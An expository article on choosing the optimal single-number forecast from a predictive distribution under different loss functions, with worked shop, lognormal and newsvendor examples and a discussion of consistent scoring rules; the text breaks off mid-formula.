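# Deriving point forecasts from a predictive distribution, and when they beat direct estimates

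## Two ways to arrive at a single-number forecast

A point forecast is a single number predicted for a quantity nobody can observe yet, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, next week's sales of a product, or a country's growth over the coming year. Forecasters rarely expect the outcome to equal that number exactly. They have in mind, or their models compute, a range of possible values, some more likely than others. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every value the outcome might take, given the information at hand. But an order form or a budget line has room for only one number. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) lists reporting requirements, market mechanisms and tradition among the reasons people still ask for single numbers.

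A forecaster who needs a single-number forecast can fit a predictive distribution and then choose the best number from it, or train a model to produce the number directly. Both practices are common, and from the same data they can give different forecasts, with different accuracy. To compare them, the forecaster first has to decide what "best" means, which depends on the consequences of different errors.

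### One distribution, several best numbers

A shop stocks a slow-selling spare part. Based on past weeks, the owner gives a probability of 0.4 to selling none next week, 0.3 to selling one, 0.1 to selling two and 0.2 to selling ten. She includes ten because a local garage sometimes buys in bulk. These probabilities are her predictive distribution, and she still has to decide which single number to use as her forecast.

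The forecast could be zero, the most likely value, which statisticians call the mode. It could also be one, the median, because the outcome has at least a 50% chance of being one or lower and at least a 50% chance of being one or higher. The mean is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Here it is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.5, a quantity the shop could not actually sell.

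To choose among them the owner needs a loss function, a rule L(x, y) giving the cost of forecasting x when the outcome turns out to be y. Squared error charges (x − y)². Absolute error charges the size of the miss, |x − y|. A third rule charges nothing for an exact hit and 1 for any miss, however small. The expected loss of a forecast is its average cost over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a forecast of 1 under absolute error it is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.3. The same sum for other forecasts and the other two rules gives this:

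| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.70 | 2.5 | **0.6** |
| 1 | 16.70 | **2.3** | 0.7 |
| 2 | 14.70 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | **14.45** | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 70.70 | 7.5 | 0.8 |

The lowest figure in each column falls in a different row. Under squared error the best forecast is the mean. Squaring makes a miss of ten units count a hundred times as much as a miss of one, so the occasional bulk order pulls the forecast up. (The 14.45 in that row is also the variance, the usual measure of spread, which is the average squared distance of the outcome from the mean.) Under absolute error the owner can consider one unit at a time. Raising the forecast from 0 to 1 saves a unit of error with probability 0.6 and adds one with probability 0.4, so the expected error falls. Raising it again to 2 saves a unit with probability only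 0.3, so she stops at 1, the median. If only exact hits count, she forecasts the mode.

Perhaps none of the three suits the shop. Suppose each unit the owner runs short costs her £9 in lost profit and each unit left over costs £1 to store. Then stocking none has an expected cost of £22.50, stocking two £15.50, and stocking ten £7.50. Ten is the 90% quantile of her distribution, the lowest value that demand has at least a 90% chance of staying at or below. The median is the 50% quantile. The same distribution therefore gives her four defensible forecasts, from 0 to 10.

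The best forecast also depends on the loss when the distribution is smooth. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, a 2022 commentary on forecast evaluation, gives the example of a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. With shape 2 and scale 1, the best forecast is the mean, 2, under squared error and the median, about 1.678, under absolute error. It is about 0.693 under absolute percentage error, which measures the miss as a percentage of the outcome. The mean and median coincide when a distribution is symmetric, but daily sales of one product in one store are not symmetrically distributed.

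### The general rule

The owner did the same thing each time, and it works for any loss function. Write F for the predictive distribution and Y for the outcome, still unknown. The optimal point forecast is

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \mathbb{E}_F[L(x, Y)],$$

that is, the number x with the lowest expected loss when Y follows F. With a handful of outcomes the expectation is a weighted sum like the ones above, and with a continuous range it is an integral. Statisticians call the answer the Bayes act or Bayes rule. It need not be unique: had the owner put probability one half on selling none and one half on selling two, every number from 0 to 2 would have had the same expected absolute error. It need not exist either, though Gneiting notes that in most practical cases it does.

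A request for someone's "best prediction" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a loss function. Two people with identical beliefs can honestly give different numbers, one reporting a mean and the other a median, and readers have to guess which is which. In *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction*, Clarke and Yao (2023) discuss a 1907 competition to guess the dressed weight of an ox, with 787 valid entries. To treat each entry as the mean of the entrant's private distribution, they have to assume that he was trying to minimize expected squared error. The prize went to the closest guess, which gave entrants a different incentive from minimizing squared error.

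### Where the rule came from

The mathematician Abraham Wald began the theory behind the rule in a 1939 paper and developed it fully in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which treats estimation as one kind of decision among many. A "weight function" gives the loss from taking a decision when a particular distribution is the true one, and the risk of a procedure is its expected loss plus the cost of gathering the data. Given a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible true distributions before any data arrive, the Bayes solution is the procedure with the lowest average risk.

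Wald thought that experimenters usually do not know the prior and so cannot find the Bayes solution. His interest in Bayes solutions was largely mathematical. He had proved in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947) that, under weak conditions, for any other procedure there is a Bayes solution whose risk is no higher, whatever the truth is.

Wald's Bayes solution minimises average loss over everything the experimenter might observe, while the shop owner minimised expected loss for one week, given the information she already had. The two agree because minimising expected loss for each possible set of observations also minimises the overall average. The forecaster can therefore wait for the data, work out the distribution of the outcome given those data, and choose the forecast with the lowest expected loss under that distribution. Chamberlain (2000) sets out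 this argument and adds that it holds only if the forecasting rule can take any form. A forecaster who must use a straight-line formula cannot minimise case by case, because changing the formula to improve the forecast for one case also changes the forecasts for others.

Economists took the idea into forecasting in the 1960s. In a 1965 paper on regression, Arnold Zellner and V. Karuppan Chetty derived a Bayesian predictive density for future outcomes and used it for prediction and decision problems. In *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (1969, reprinted 2001), Clive Granger criticized the habit of assuming squared error, arguing that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are frequently lopsided. He suggested adding a constant to the usual forecast, which he described as useful although suboptimal. He proved that under fairly general conditions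 the constant can be zero if the cost function is symmetric, and he gave a simple expression for it when over- and under-forecasting cost different amounts per unit. A constant shift works well when the noise is equally large in every case. If some weeks are much less predictable than others, the right shift varies from week to week, and the forecaster needs each week's distribution to find it.

Even so, forecasters kept scoring point forecasts with whatever error measure was customary. Gneiting showed the problem by simulating a volatile asset price. A "statistician" who knows the true process reports the mean of the correct distribution every day, while a "pessimist" always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The statistician has the right distribution but reports the wrong feature of it for this error measure. Reporting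 the median, which is 0.455 times the mean in this process, lowers the error to 0.86. The expected-loss rule is still in use. *The Simulacrum* (2026), on pretraining models for time-series forecasting, defines its ideal forecaster by a user-specified loss and arrives at the same minimiser in the standard Bayesian case.

### Derived and direct forecasts

The rule takes the predictive distribution as given. In practice, forecasters must estimate it from data. It is usually a conditional distribution, meaning the distribution of the outcome given facts such as the price, the season or the last few weeks' sales.

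The usual first step is to pick a family of distributions with adjustable parameters. The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability, or probability density, that it assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the setting with the highest likelihood. Bayesian forecasters instead combine the likelihood with a prior and average over all the settings that remain plausible. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) works through the case of normally distributed data with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. The predictive distribution has a variance of 1 plus a term for the remaining uncertainty about the mean, and that term shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

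A derived forecast follows in two steps. Awasthi, Das and colleagues (2021), in *On the benefits of maximum likelihood estimation for Regression and Forecasting*, define them for past cases i = 1, …, n with known facts zᵢ and outcomes yᵢ. First fit the parameters θ of the conditional distribution p by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^n -\log p(y_i \mid z_i; \theta).$$

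The forecaster then reports, for a new case with facts z, the number x that minimises the expected value of L(x, Y) when Y follows p(· | z; θ̂). The first step does not use the loss function, so the same fitted model can supply a mean to one user and a 90% quantile to another.

A direct forecast skips the distribution. The forecaster chooses a class of formulas h that turn facts into numbers, perhaps straight lines or neural networks of a certain size, and picks the one with the lowest average loss on the past cases:

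$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(h(z_i), y_i).$$

L in this formula is the target loss, the loss used to judge the forecasts. If the target loss changes, the forecaster has to retrain the model.

Suppose the shop owner has only fifty weeks of sales records. With the direct method, she calculates what each stock level would have cost her over those weeks and chooses the cheapest. With the derived method, she fits a distribution for counts to the fifty figures and uses it to compute the expected cost of each stock level. The integrated forecast is a hybrid. She keeps the family of distributions but sets its parameters so that the resulting stock levels would have cost the least in the past, whether or not the fitted distribution describes sales well. Operations researchers use other names for these methods. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus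 Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) uses the first term in its title for the derived method, the second for the integrated one and the third for the direct one.

A fair comparison uses held-out data, which the forecaster sets aside only for scoring. Scores on the training data overstate a model's accuracy because the model has already been fitted to the noise in those data. They favor the direct forecast in particular, because it is chosen to have the lowest average target loss on the training data of any formula in its class.

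### Why neither method wins in advance

Training on the loss that will be used to score the forecast seems the obvious choice, and Awasthi and colleagues describe it as perhaps the most common practice. Econometricians have explicitly argued that a forecaster who knows the evaluation loss should also use it for estimation. The derived method instead fits the whole distribution, including parts that may have no bearing on the number she needs.

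However, the derived method can use the shape of the noise, which direct training ignores. Suppose the owner wants the 90% quantile. Only about five of her fifty weekly records lie above it, so the direct estimate depends heavily on what sales happened to be in those few busy weeks. A fitted distribution uses all fifty records, because its assumed shape links the quiet weeks to the busy ones. This adds information if sales really have that shape. Otherwise, the quiet weeks distort the estimate for the busy ones, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

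Awasthi and colleagues consider a case in which the outcomes are counts, the target loss is squared error, and either method would find the right formula given enough data. Even there, they write, it is unclear beforehand which will do better, since the derived method uses the distribution family and the direct method optimizes the target loss. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that with plenty of data, the derived method performs best, the integrated method second and the direct method last when the family contains the true distribution, and that this order reverses when it does not.

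## The best single number under each loss function

A forecaster with a predictive distribution and a loss function can plot the expected loss against the forecast x and find the curve's lowest point. If the curve is smooth, its slope at that point is zero, which is called the first-order condition. Raising the forecast a little from there would save as much expected loss as it adds.

An outcome whose logarithm is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a lognormal distribution, a common model for positive quantities such as prices and sales. Such an outcome is below 1 half the time, but exceeds 3.60 one time in ten. Its density is f(y), and the probability that it is x or less is F(x).

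### Squared error and absolute error

The slope of the expected squared error is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2] = 2\,(x-\mathbb{E}[Y]),$$

which is zero when x is the mean. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, reach the same answer without calculus. Writing μ for the mean, they show that

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(\mu-Y)^2]=(x-\mu)^2.$$

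A forecast two units from the mean therefore adds four to the expected loss, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as its variance is finite. In the lognormal example, the mean is e^½, or about 1.65.

Under absolute error, the shop owner's unit-by-unit reasoning also works for small steps. Raising the forecast x slightly increases the loss with probability F(x) and reduces it by the same amount with probability 1 − F(x), so the slope of the expected loss is 2F(x) − 1. The slope is zero at the median, where F(x) = ½. The median is 1 in the example, and reporting the mean instead raises the expected absolute error from 1.13 to 1.26.

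This kind of mismatch can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulate the failure times of 10,000 products. Two invented forecasters know everything about a product except the length of the last part of its life, which has an exponential distribution with a mean of one month. "HighInfoHannah" uses that distribution, while "PessimisticPenny" wrongly uses one with a mean of half a month. If both report means, Hannah's expected absolute error is 0.74 months and Penny's is 0.71, so the forecaster with the wrong distribution ranks first. If both report medians, Hannah ranks first, with an error of 0.69 months to Penny's 0.76.

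### Losses that treat high and low forecasts differently

Pinball loss charges α per unit when the forecast is too low and 1 − α per unit when it is too high, where α is a number between 0 and 1. The slope of the expected loss is

$$(1-\alpha)F(x)-\alpha\,(1-F(x)) = F(x)-\alpha,$$

so the best forecast is the α quantile. Only the ratio of the two charges matters. With the shop owner's £9 and £1, α is 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The 90% quantile of the lognormal example is 3.60. When outcomes are whole numbers F rises in jumps and may never equal α exactly, and the forecaster takes the first value at which it reaches or passes α.

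Asymmetric squared error applies the same pair of weights to squared misses. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-x)_+]=(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)_+],$$

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The solution is the α expectile, which Newey and Powell introduced in 1987. At α = ½ it is the mean. A quantile depends only on how probable the outcomes on each side are, but an expectile also depends on how far away they lie. For a normal distribution the 90% expectile is 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, well short of the 90% quantile at 1.28. In the lognormal example the long right tail lifts it to 3.77, above the 90% quantile.

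Linex loss, short for linear-exponential, is

$$L(x,y)=e^{a(x-y)}-a(x-y)-1.$$

If a is positive, the cost of forecasting too high grows exponentially and the cost of forecasting too low grows roughly in proportion to the miss. If a is negative, it is the other way round. The first-order condition is E[exp(a(x − Y))] = 1, and solving for x gives

$$\hat{x}=-\frac{1}{a}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aY}\big].$$

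For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this simplifies to μ − aσ²/2. The optimal forecast shifts from the mean, away from the side where errors cause greater loss, by an amount proportional to the variance. In the lognormal example with a = 1, the optimum is 0.96. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) applies the general formula to property data, approximating the expectation by averaging over simulated outcomes.

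In *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment*, Cressie (2022) compares the quantile and linex forecasts for the crest of a river in flood, where forecasting too low is the worse mistake. He cites an insurance executive's remark that only 3% of Australian spending on such disasters goes on prevention and planning, and 97% on cleaning up. He suggests forecasting the crest by its 97% quantile, which for a normal distribution is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean. Linex loss gives the same forecast if −aσ/2 = 1.88, that is, a = −3.76/σ. The match holds only for that σ, because if the standard deviation doubles while a stays fixed, the quantile is twice as far above the mean and the linex forecast is four times as far.

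### Near misses and very large ones

The rule that counts only exact hits, known as zero-one loss, works for the shop because sales are whole numbers. For a continuous outcome every exact value has probability zero, so every forecast has an expected loss of 1 and none is best. The usual repair is to count a forecast as a hit if it comes within some tolerance c. The expected loss is then 1 − F(x + c) + F(x − c), and its slope is zero when

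$$f(x+c)=f(x-c).$$

As Gneiting explains, the optimum is the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that holds the most probability, and the mode is the limit of these midpoints as c shrinks to zero. For the lognormal example, the optimum is √(e⁻² + c²), which is 0.44 for a tolerance of c = 0.25, 0.38 for c = 0.1, and 0.37 in the limit.

The scale of the tolerance also matters. In 2001, Henderson, Jones and Stare proposed counting a forecast of a patient's remaining lifetime as correct if it is within a factor of two, so a forecast of two months is correct if death comes after one to four months. This tolerance is fixed on the logarithmic scale. In the lognormal example, the logarithm is symmetric around 0, so the best forecast is e⁰ = 1 rather than 0.37.

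Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. With a threshold δ, it is

$$L(x,y)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12(x-y)^2 & \text{if } |x-y|\le\delta,\\[2pt] \delta|x-y|-\tfrac12\delta^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Under Huber loss, the best forecast is the x for which the errors x − Y, capped at δ in either direction, average zero. It approaches the median as δ shrinks toward zero and the mean as δ grows. In the lognormal example, the best forecast with δ = 1 is 1.15.

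*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2021) explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss. The Bureau asked its forecasters for a single maximum temperature but had no policy on which feature of their predictive distribution to report. Its staff judged five errors of 1°C to be better than four perfect forecasts and one error of 4°C. They also judged an error of 9°C followed by a perfect forecast to be better than an error of 8°C followed by one of 4°C. Absolute error gets the first comparison wrong, and squared error narrowly gets the second wrong, with a mean of 40.5 against 40. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C agrees with the staff on both.

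### Percentages, relative errors and logarithms

Absolute percentage error, |x − y|/y, is popular in business. Gneiting cites three surveys, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it. For positive outcomes its expectation is

$$\int_0^\infty |x-y|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy,$$

which is an expected absolute error in which each outcome has a weight of 1/y. Suppose f(y)/y has a finite integral. Dividing by that integral produces a new density g, and the expression becomes a constant times the expected absolute error under g. The best forecast is therefore the median of g:

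$$\int_0^{\hat{x}}\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy=\frac12\int_0^\infty\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

Gneiting proves a general result for weighted losses. If a loss is multiplied by a weight w(y), the rule that gave the best point forecast under the original loss still works, but it must be applied to the density proportional to w(y)f(y) instead of the predictive density f(y).

Multiplying a lognormal density by a power of y gives another lognormal. In the example, dividing by y lowers the log-mean from 0 to −1, so the optimum is e⁻¹, or 0.37, which is also the mode of the original distribution. West (2020) shows in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* that the two coincide for every lognormal distribution, but this does not extend to other shapes. The gamma distribution mentioned earlier, with shape 2 and scale 1, has its mode at 1 and its percentage-error optimum at 0.693.

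The optimum is low because a positive forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of the outcome, while one that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. In the lognormal example, the expected percentage error is 68% at the optimum, 113% at the median and 197% at the mean. A forecast of zero is always wrong by exactly 100%, so it scores better than the median.

The best forecast under percentage error is only slightly below the median when outcomes vary little compared with their size. Two of West's lognormal examples have medians of 7 and 14 and log-variances of 0.04 and 0.09, and their best forecasts are 6.73 and 12.80. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) illustrates the same effect by adding a constant to every outcome. As the constant grows, the best forecast approaches the median. Few forecasters report the best forecast under percentage error,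 which *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series* (2018) attributes to the rarity of full predictive distributions in demand forecasting.

Relative error divides by the forecast instead, |x − y|/x. The weight now depends on x, so Gneiting's rule does not apply directly, but a little algebra helps:

$$\frac{|x-y|}{x}=y\left|\frac1x-\frac1y\right|.$$

This is the absolute error of the reciprocal with a weight of y. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of positive numbers but leaves the middle one in the middle. The best forecast is therefore the median of the density proportional to y·f(y), and its first-order condition is

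$$\int_0^{\hat{x}}y f(y)\,dy=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

For sales, half of the expected volume comes from weeks in which sales are at or below the optimal forecast. In the lognormal example, the weight raises the log-mean to 1, so the optimal forecast is e, or about 2.72. Here the limits are reversed, so the relative error is at most 1 when the forecast is too high and has no upper limit when it is too low.

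Squaring the two errors moves the best point forecasts further apart. Under squared percentage error, (x − y)²/y², the best forecast is E[1/Y]/E[1/Y²], which is 0.22 in the example. Under squared relative error, (x − y)²/x², it is E[Y²]/E[Y], or 4.48.

These biases can affect which method a forecaster selects. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods that always give figures below the mean or median generally score better under percentage errors, and those that give higher figures score better under relative errors. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection and model estimation*, Tofallis proposes using the logarithm of the prediction divided by the outcome to avoid the bias towards low predictions.

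Squaring that logarithm gives the loss (log x − log y)², which charges the same for a forecast of double the outcome as for one of half. This is ordinary squared error on the log scale, so the best value of log x is the mean of log Y:

$$\hat{x}=\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log Y]\big).$$

A forecaster who predicts the average logarithm and then takes its exponential reports the geometric mean, which is 1 in the lognormal example. It equals the median there because the logarithm is symmetrically distributed, but it is 39% below the mean.

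Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that, for any one-to-one transformation g, the forecast g⁻¹(E[g(Y)]) minimizes the expected value of the loss (g(x) − g(y))². The forecaster averages the transformed outcome and then undoes the transformation. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so if sales can be zero, the shop owner could use log(1 + y) instead. Her best forecast would then be 1.22 units.

The following table puts the results in order of size for the lognormal example.

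| Loss | Condition at the optimum | What to report | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared percentage error | E[(x − Y)/Y²] = 0 | E[1/Y] / E[1/Y²] | 0.22 |
| Absolute percentage error | half the area under f(y)/y lies below x | median of the density proportional to f(y)/y | 0.37 |
| Zero-one, tolerance c shrinking to 0 | f(x + c) = f(x − c) | mode | 0.37 |
| Linex, a = 1 | E[exp(a(x − Y))] = 1 | −(1/a) log E[exp(−aY)] | 0.96 |
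| Absolute error | F(x) = ½ | median | 1.00 |
| Squared error of logarithms | log x = E[log Y] | geometric mean | 1.00 |
| Huber, threshold 1 | capped errors average zero | a value between median and mean | 1.15 |
| Squared error | x = E[Y] | mean | 1.65 |
| Relative error | half the area under y·f(y) lies below x | median of the density proportional to y·f(y) | 2.72 |
| Pinball, α = 0.9 | F(x) = α | 90% quantile | 3.60 |
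| Asymmetric squared error, α = 0.9 | weighted average misses balance | 90% expectile | 3.77 |
| Squared relative error | E[Y(x − Y)] = 0 | E[Y²] / E[Y] | 4.48 |

The largest value is about twenty times the smallest.

### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting's asset-price simulation, in which a pessimist beat a fully informed statistician on absolute error, also covered three other losses. Each day's price is Yₜ = Zₜ², where Zₜ is normal with mean 0 and variance σₜ². This variance is the sum of 0.05, three quarters of the previous day's variance, and a fifth of the previous day's price. A large price therefore tends to raise the next day's variance, and volatile periods persist. The long-run average of the variance is 1.

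The statistician knows σₜ² and reports it each day, because it is the true mean of that day's price. The pessimist always reports 0.05, and a third forecaster, the optimist, always reports 5. Gneiting then adds "Mr. Bayes", who also knows σₜ² but tailors his report to each loss function. Their average losses over 100,000 days were as follows, with percentage error given as a multiple of the outcome, so 1 means 100%.

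| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician reports the mean, which is the optimal point forecast under only one of the four losses, squared error. That is also the only loss under which she beats both the optimist and the pessimist. Under each of the other three, she loses to one of them, although both ignore the data.

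Under absolute error, she loses narrowly to the pessimist even in expectation. When the variance is 1, the expected absolute error is 0.968 for her forecast of 1 and 0.962 for the pessimist's forecast of 0.05. The square of a normal variable is usually small and occasionally very large, so her forecast is too high on about two days in three. Mr. Bayes avoids this by reporting the median.

The average percentage error depends almost entirely on the days when the price is close to zero. On about 8% of days, the price is less than a hundredth of the statistician's forecast, so her percentage error exceeds 9,900%. When the price is tiny, the percentage error is roughly the forecast divided by the price, so the average is nearly proportional to the forecast. The optimist's forecast is a hundred times the pessimist's, so his average error is also about a hundred times larger.

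Relative error divides each miss by the forecast, which favors the optimist. On most days the price is below his forecast of 5, so his error is at most 1. The pessimist forecasts 0.05, so a price near the average of about 1 gives him an error of nearly 20. Mr. Bayes reports the median of the density proportional to y·f(y), which is 2.366σₜ² for this process. The multiplier depends on the tails of Z's distribution, and it rises to 3.405 if Z has a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces extreme values more often. Patton had earlier estimated this value as 3.096 using simulation and numerical methods.

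### When no best number exists

Mr. Bayes scored 1.00 under percentage error by forecasting 0.0000000001 every day. The rule for percentage error is to rescale f(y)/y into a density and take the median, but the forecaster cannot do that for this process. Near zero, the density f(y) of the price behaves like 1/√y, so f(y)/y behaves like 1/y^1.5, and the area under that curve is infinite.

Every positive forecast then has an infinite expected percentage error, but we can still compare two of them. Whenever the price is below both, the larger forecast's percentage error is greater by the difference between the forecasts divided by the price. This excess has an infinite average, which the days when the larger forecast does better cannot offset. The smaller of two positive forecasts is therefore always better, and since there is no smallest positive number, no positive forecast is best. Only a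 forecast of exactly zero cannot be improved by lowering it, and its error is 100% every day.

A similar problem arises when outcomes can be positive or negative. In the examples in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models*, a model that minimizes percentage error predicts zero, or very close to zero, wherever the outcome can take either sign. This keeps the error at about 100% and avoids a larger one.

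Percentage error is undefined when a product sells nothing, because it requires dividing by zero. West describes a loss function that uses the ordinary percentage error when the product sells and a penalty that depends on the forecast x when it does not. If the penalty is x itself and the spare-parts shop forecasts zero, the loss is 1 in every week with a sale, so the expected loss is 0.60. If the shop forecasts one unit, the loss is 1 in the 40% of weeks without a sale, and the misses in the other weeks add 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23, for a total of 0.63. Zero is the best forecast, even though the shop sells something in most weeks.

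*Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses a gentler penalty, x/(1 + x), which never exceeds 1. This lowers the expected loss from forecasting one unit to 0.43 and makes one unit the best forecast. Minimizing absolute error can also lead to a forecast of zero. Rostami-Tabar (2026) points out in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* that if a product sells nothing on most days, its median daily sales are zero, so a forecaster minimizing absolute error will correctly predict no sales.

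Other losses can also lack an optimal forecast. If the forecaster in the lognormal example uses linex loss with a negative a, which penalizes low forecasts more heavily than high ones, the exponential penalty grows faster than the right tail thins out. Every forecast therefore has an infinite expected loss, and a higher forecast is always better than a lower one.

A small change in the distribution can have the same effect. Many business forecasters model the logarithm of sales as normal. If they also allow for uncertainty about the variance, the logarithm has a Student t distribution, which has heavier tails. West notes that f(y)/y then has no finite integral, so there is no optimum under percentage error. The mean of the outcome is also infinite, so squared error has no optimum either. He suggests cutting the distribution off at finite limits, but the best forecast under either loss then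 depends on those limits.

The median remains usable even though the expected absolute error is also infinite. The absolute errors of two forecasts can't differ by more than the distance between the forecasts, so the expected difference is finite, and the median still does best by that measure.

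## Choosing the loss or the summary to report

A loss function should reflect how much errors harm the person who acts on the forecast. Sometimes that person can calculate the harm from prices. Often the forecaster does not know who will use the forecast, or several people will use it for different purposes. She then has to choose a summary of her distribution and tell readers which one she chose.

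### From costs to a loss function

A stationer orders next year's calendars once, in October. She pays £4 for each, sells them for £10, and clears any left in January for £2. If customers want y calendars, the best she could do with perfect foresight is to order y and earn £6y. If she orders fewer, she loses £6 of profit for each calendar she is short. If she orders more, she loses £2 on each one left over, the £4 she paid less the £2 she gets back. Her loss from ordering x is therefore

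$$L(x,y)=\begin{cases}6\,(y-x) & \text{if } y>x,\\ 2\,(x-y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is eight times the pinball loss with α = 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so she should order the 75% quantile of demand. Maximising expected profit gives the same order, because her profit is £6y minus this loss and she cannot influence y. Gneiting states more generally that multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding any amount that depends only on the outcome, does not change the optimal forecast.

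Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose the stationer's predictive distribution is normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Write z for the number of standard deviations by which her order exceeds the mean, and φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative probability. Her expected cost is

$$20\,\big[\,8\,\varphi(z)+z\,(8\,\Phi(z)-6)\,\big].$$

At the 75% quantile, z is 0.674 and the order is about 113.5. The second term is zero there, so the cost is 20 × 8 × 0.318, or £50.80. Ordering the mean costs 20 × 8 × 0.399, or £63.80.

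| Order | Average number short | Average number left over | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (mean) | 8.0 | 8.0 | £63.80 |
| 110 | 4.0 | 14.0 | £51.60 |
| 113.5 (75% quantile) | 3.0 | 16.5 | **£50.80** |
| 120 | 1.7 | 21.7 | £53.30 |
| 125.6 (90% quantile) | 0.9 | 26.6 | £58.80 |

The expected cost changes little near the best order, so rough estimates of the two charges are often good enough. If she estimated the shortage charge at £4 instead of £6, she would order 108.6 and her expected cost would be £52.40, only 3% more than the minimum.

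Leaving out a cost altogether is more serious. If a disappointed customer also takes £8 of other business elsewhere, each calendar she is short costs her £14, α rises to 14/16, and the best order is 123. If customers will instead wait for a second delivery that costs her £1 extra per calendar, α falls to 1/3 and she should order 91, fewer than she expects to sell.

Some costs are not proportional to the size of the error. Suppose the stationer owes a £50 penalty under a contract if she runs out at all, on top of the lost profit. The first-order condition is then 8F(x) − 6 = 50f(x), and the best order is 119, the 83% quantile. If the standard deviation were 40, the best order would be the 79% quantile. Because the best quantile depends on the distribution, anyone forecasting for her needs to know her loss function, not just a quantile level.

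### When nobody has stated a loss

Surveys of economists and analysts usually ask for a "best prediction" without specifying a loss, so each respondent must choose which summary to report. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) note that users sometimes assume all the answers are means.

The three economists compared the point predictions of US professional forecasters with the probability distributions the same people reported. When the two disagreed, the point prediction tended to be more optimistic about the economy. A reader who saw only the point predictions could not tell whether the forecasters held optimistic beliefs or had chosen a favorable summary of less optimistic ones.

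The meteorologists Allan Murphy and Harald Daan suggested a remedy in 1985. They assumed that forecasters receive a "directive", such as an instruction to report the mean, and argued that the evaluator should choose an error measure that matches it. Gneiting develops this into two options. The person requesting the forecast can announce the loss function in advance, so that the forecaster can minimise its expected value. Or the person can name a functional, which is a single feature of a distribution such as its mean or 90% quantile, and score the forecasts with a loss that is consistent for it.

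A loss L is consistent for a functional T if reporting T(F) is always at least as good as reporting anything else:

$$\mathbb{E}_F[L(T(F),Y)]\le\mathbb{E}_F[L(x,Y)]\quad\text{for every forecast } x \text{ and every distribution } F \text{ under consideration.}$$

A loss function is consistent for a summary of the predictive distribution, such as the mean or median, if reporting that summary minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. Absolute error, for example, is consistent for the median, so a forecaster who is told to report her mean but is scored by absolute error has a reason to report her median instead when the two differ.

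When forecasts are judged by several error measures, it can be impossible to do best on all of them. Gneiting describes US Census Bureau plans to judge population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error. The best estimate is the mean under the first measure and a lower number under the second, so no set of estimates could be best on both. He suggests that the Bureau's leadership name a target functional. If a forecasting competition uses losses that require different functionals, the organisers should let entrants submit a separate forecast for each.

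An organiser can also learn about a forecaster's uncertainty without asking for probabilities. If the forecaster answers the same question under several pinball losses, each with a different α, her answers reveal several quantiles of her distribution.

### Every loss for the mean, and every loss for a quantile

Squared error is only one of many losses that are consistent for the mean. Take any convex function ψ, one whose graph curves upwards, and draw the tangent to it at the forecast x. The height of the curve above this tangent at the outcome y is

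$$L(x,y)=\psi(y)-\psi(x)-\psi'(x)\,(y-x).$$

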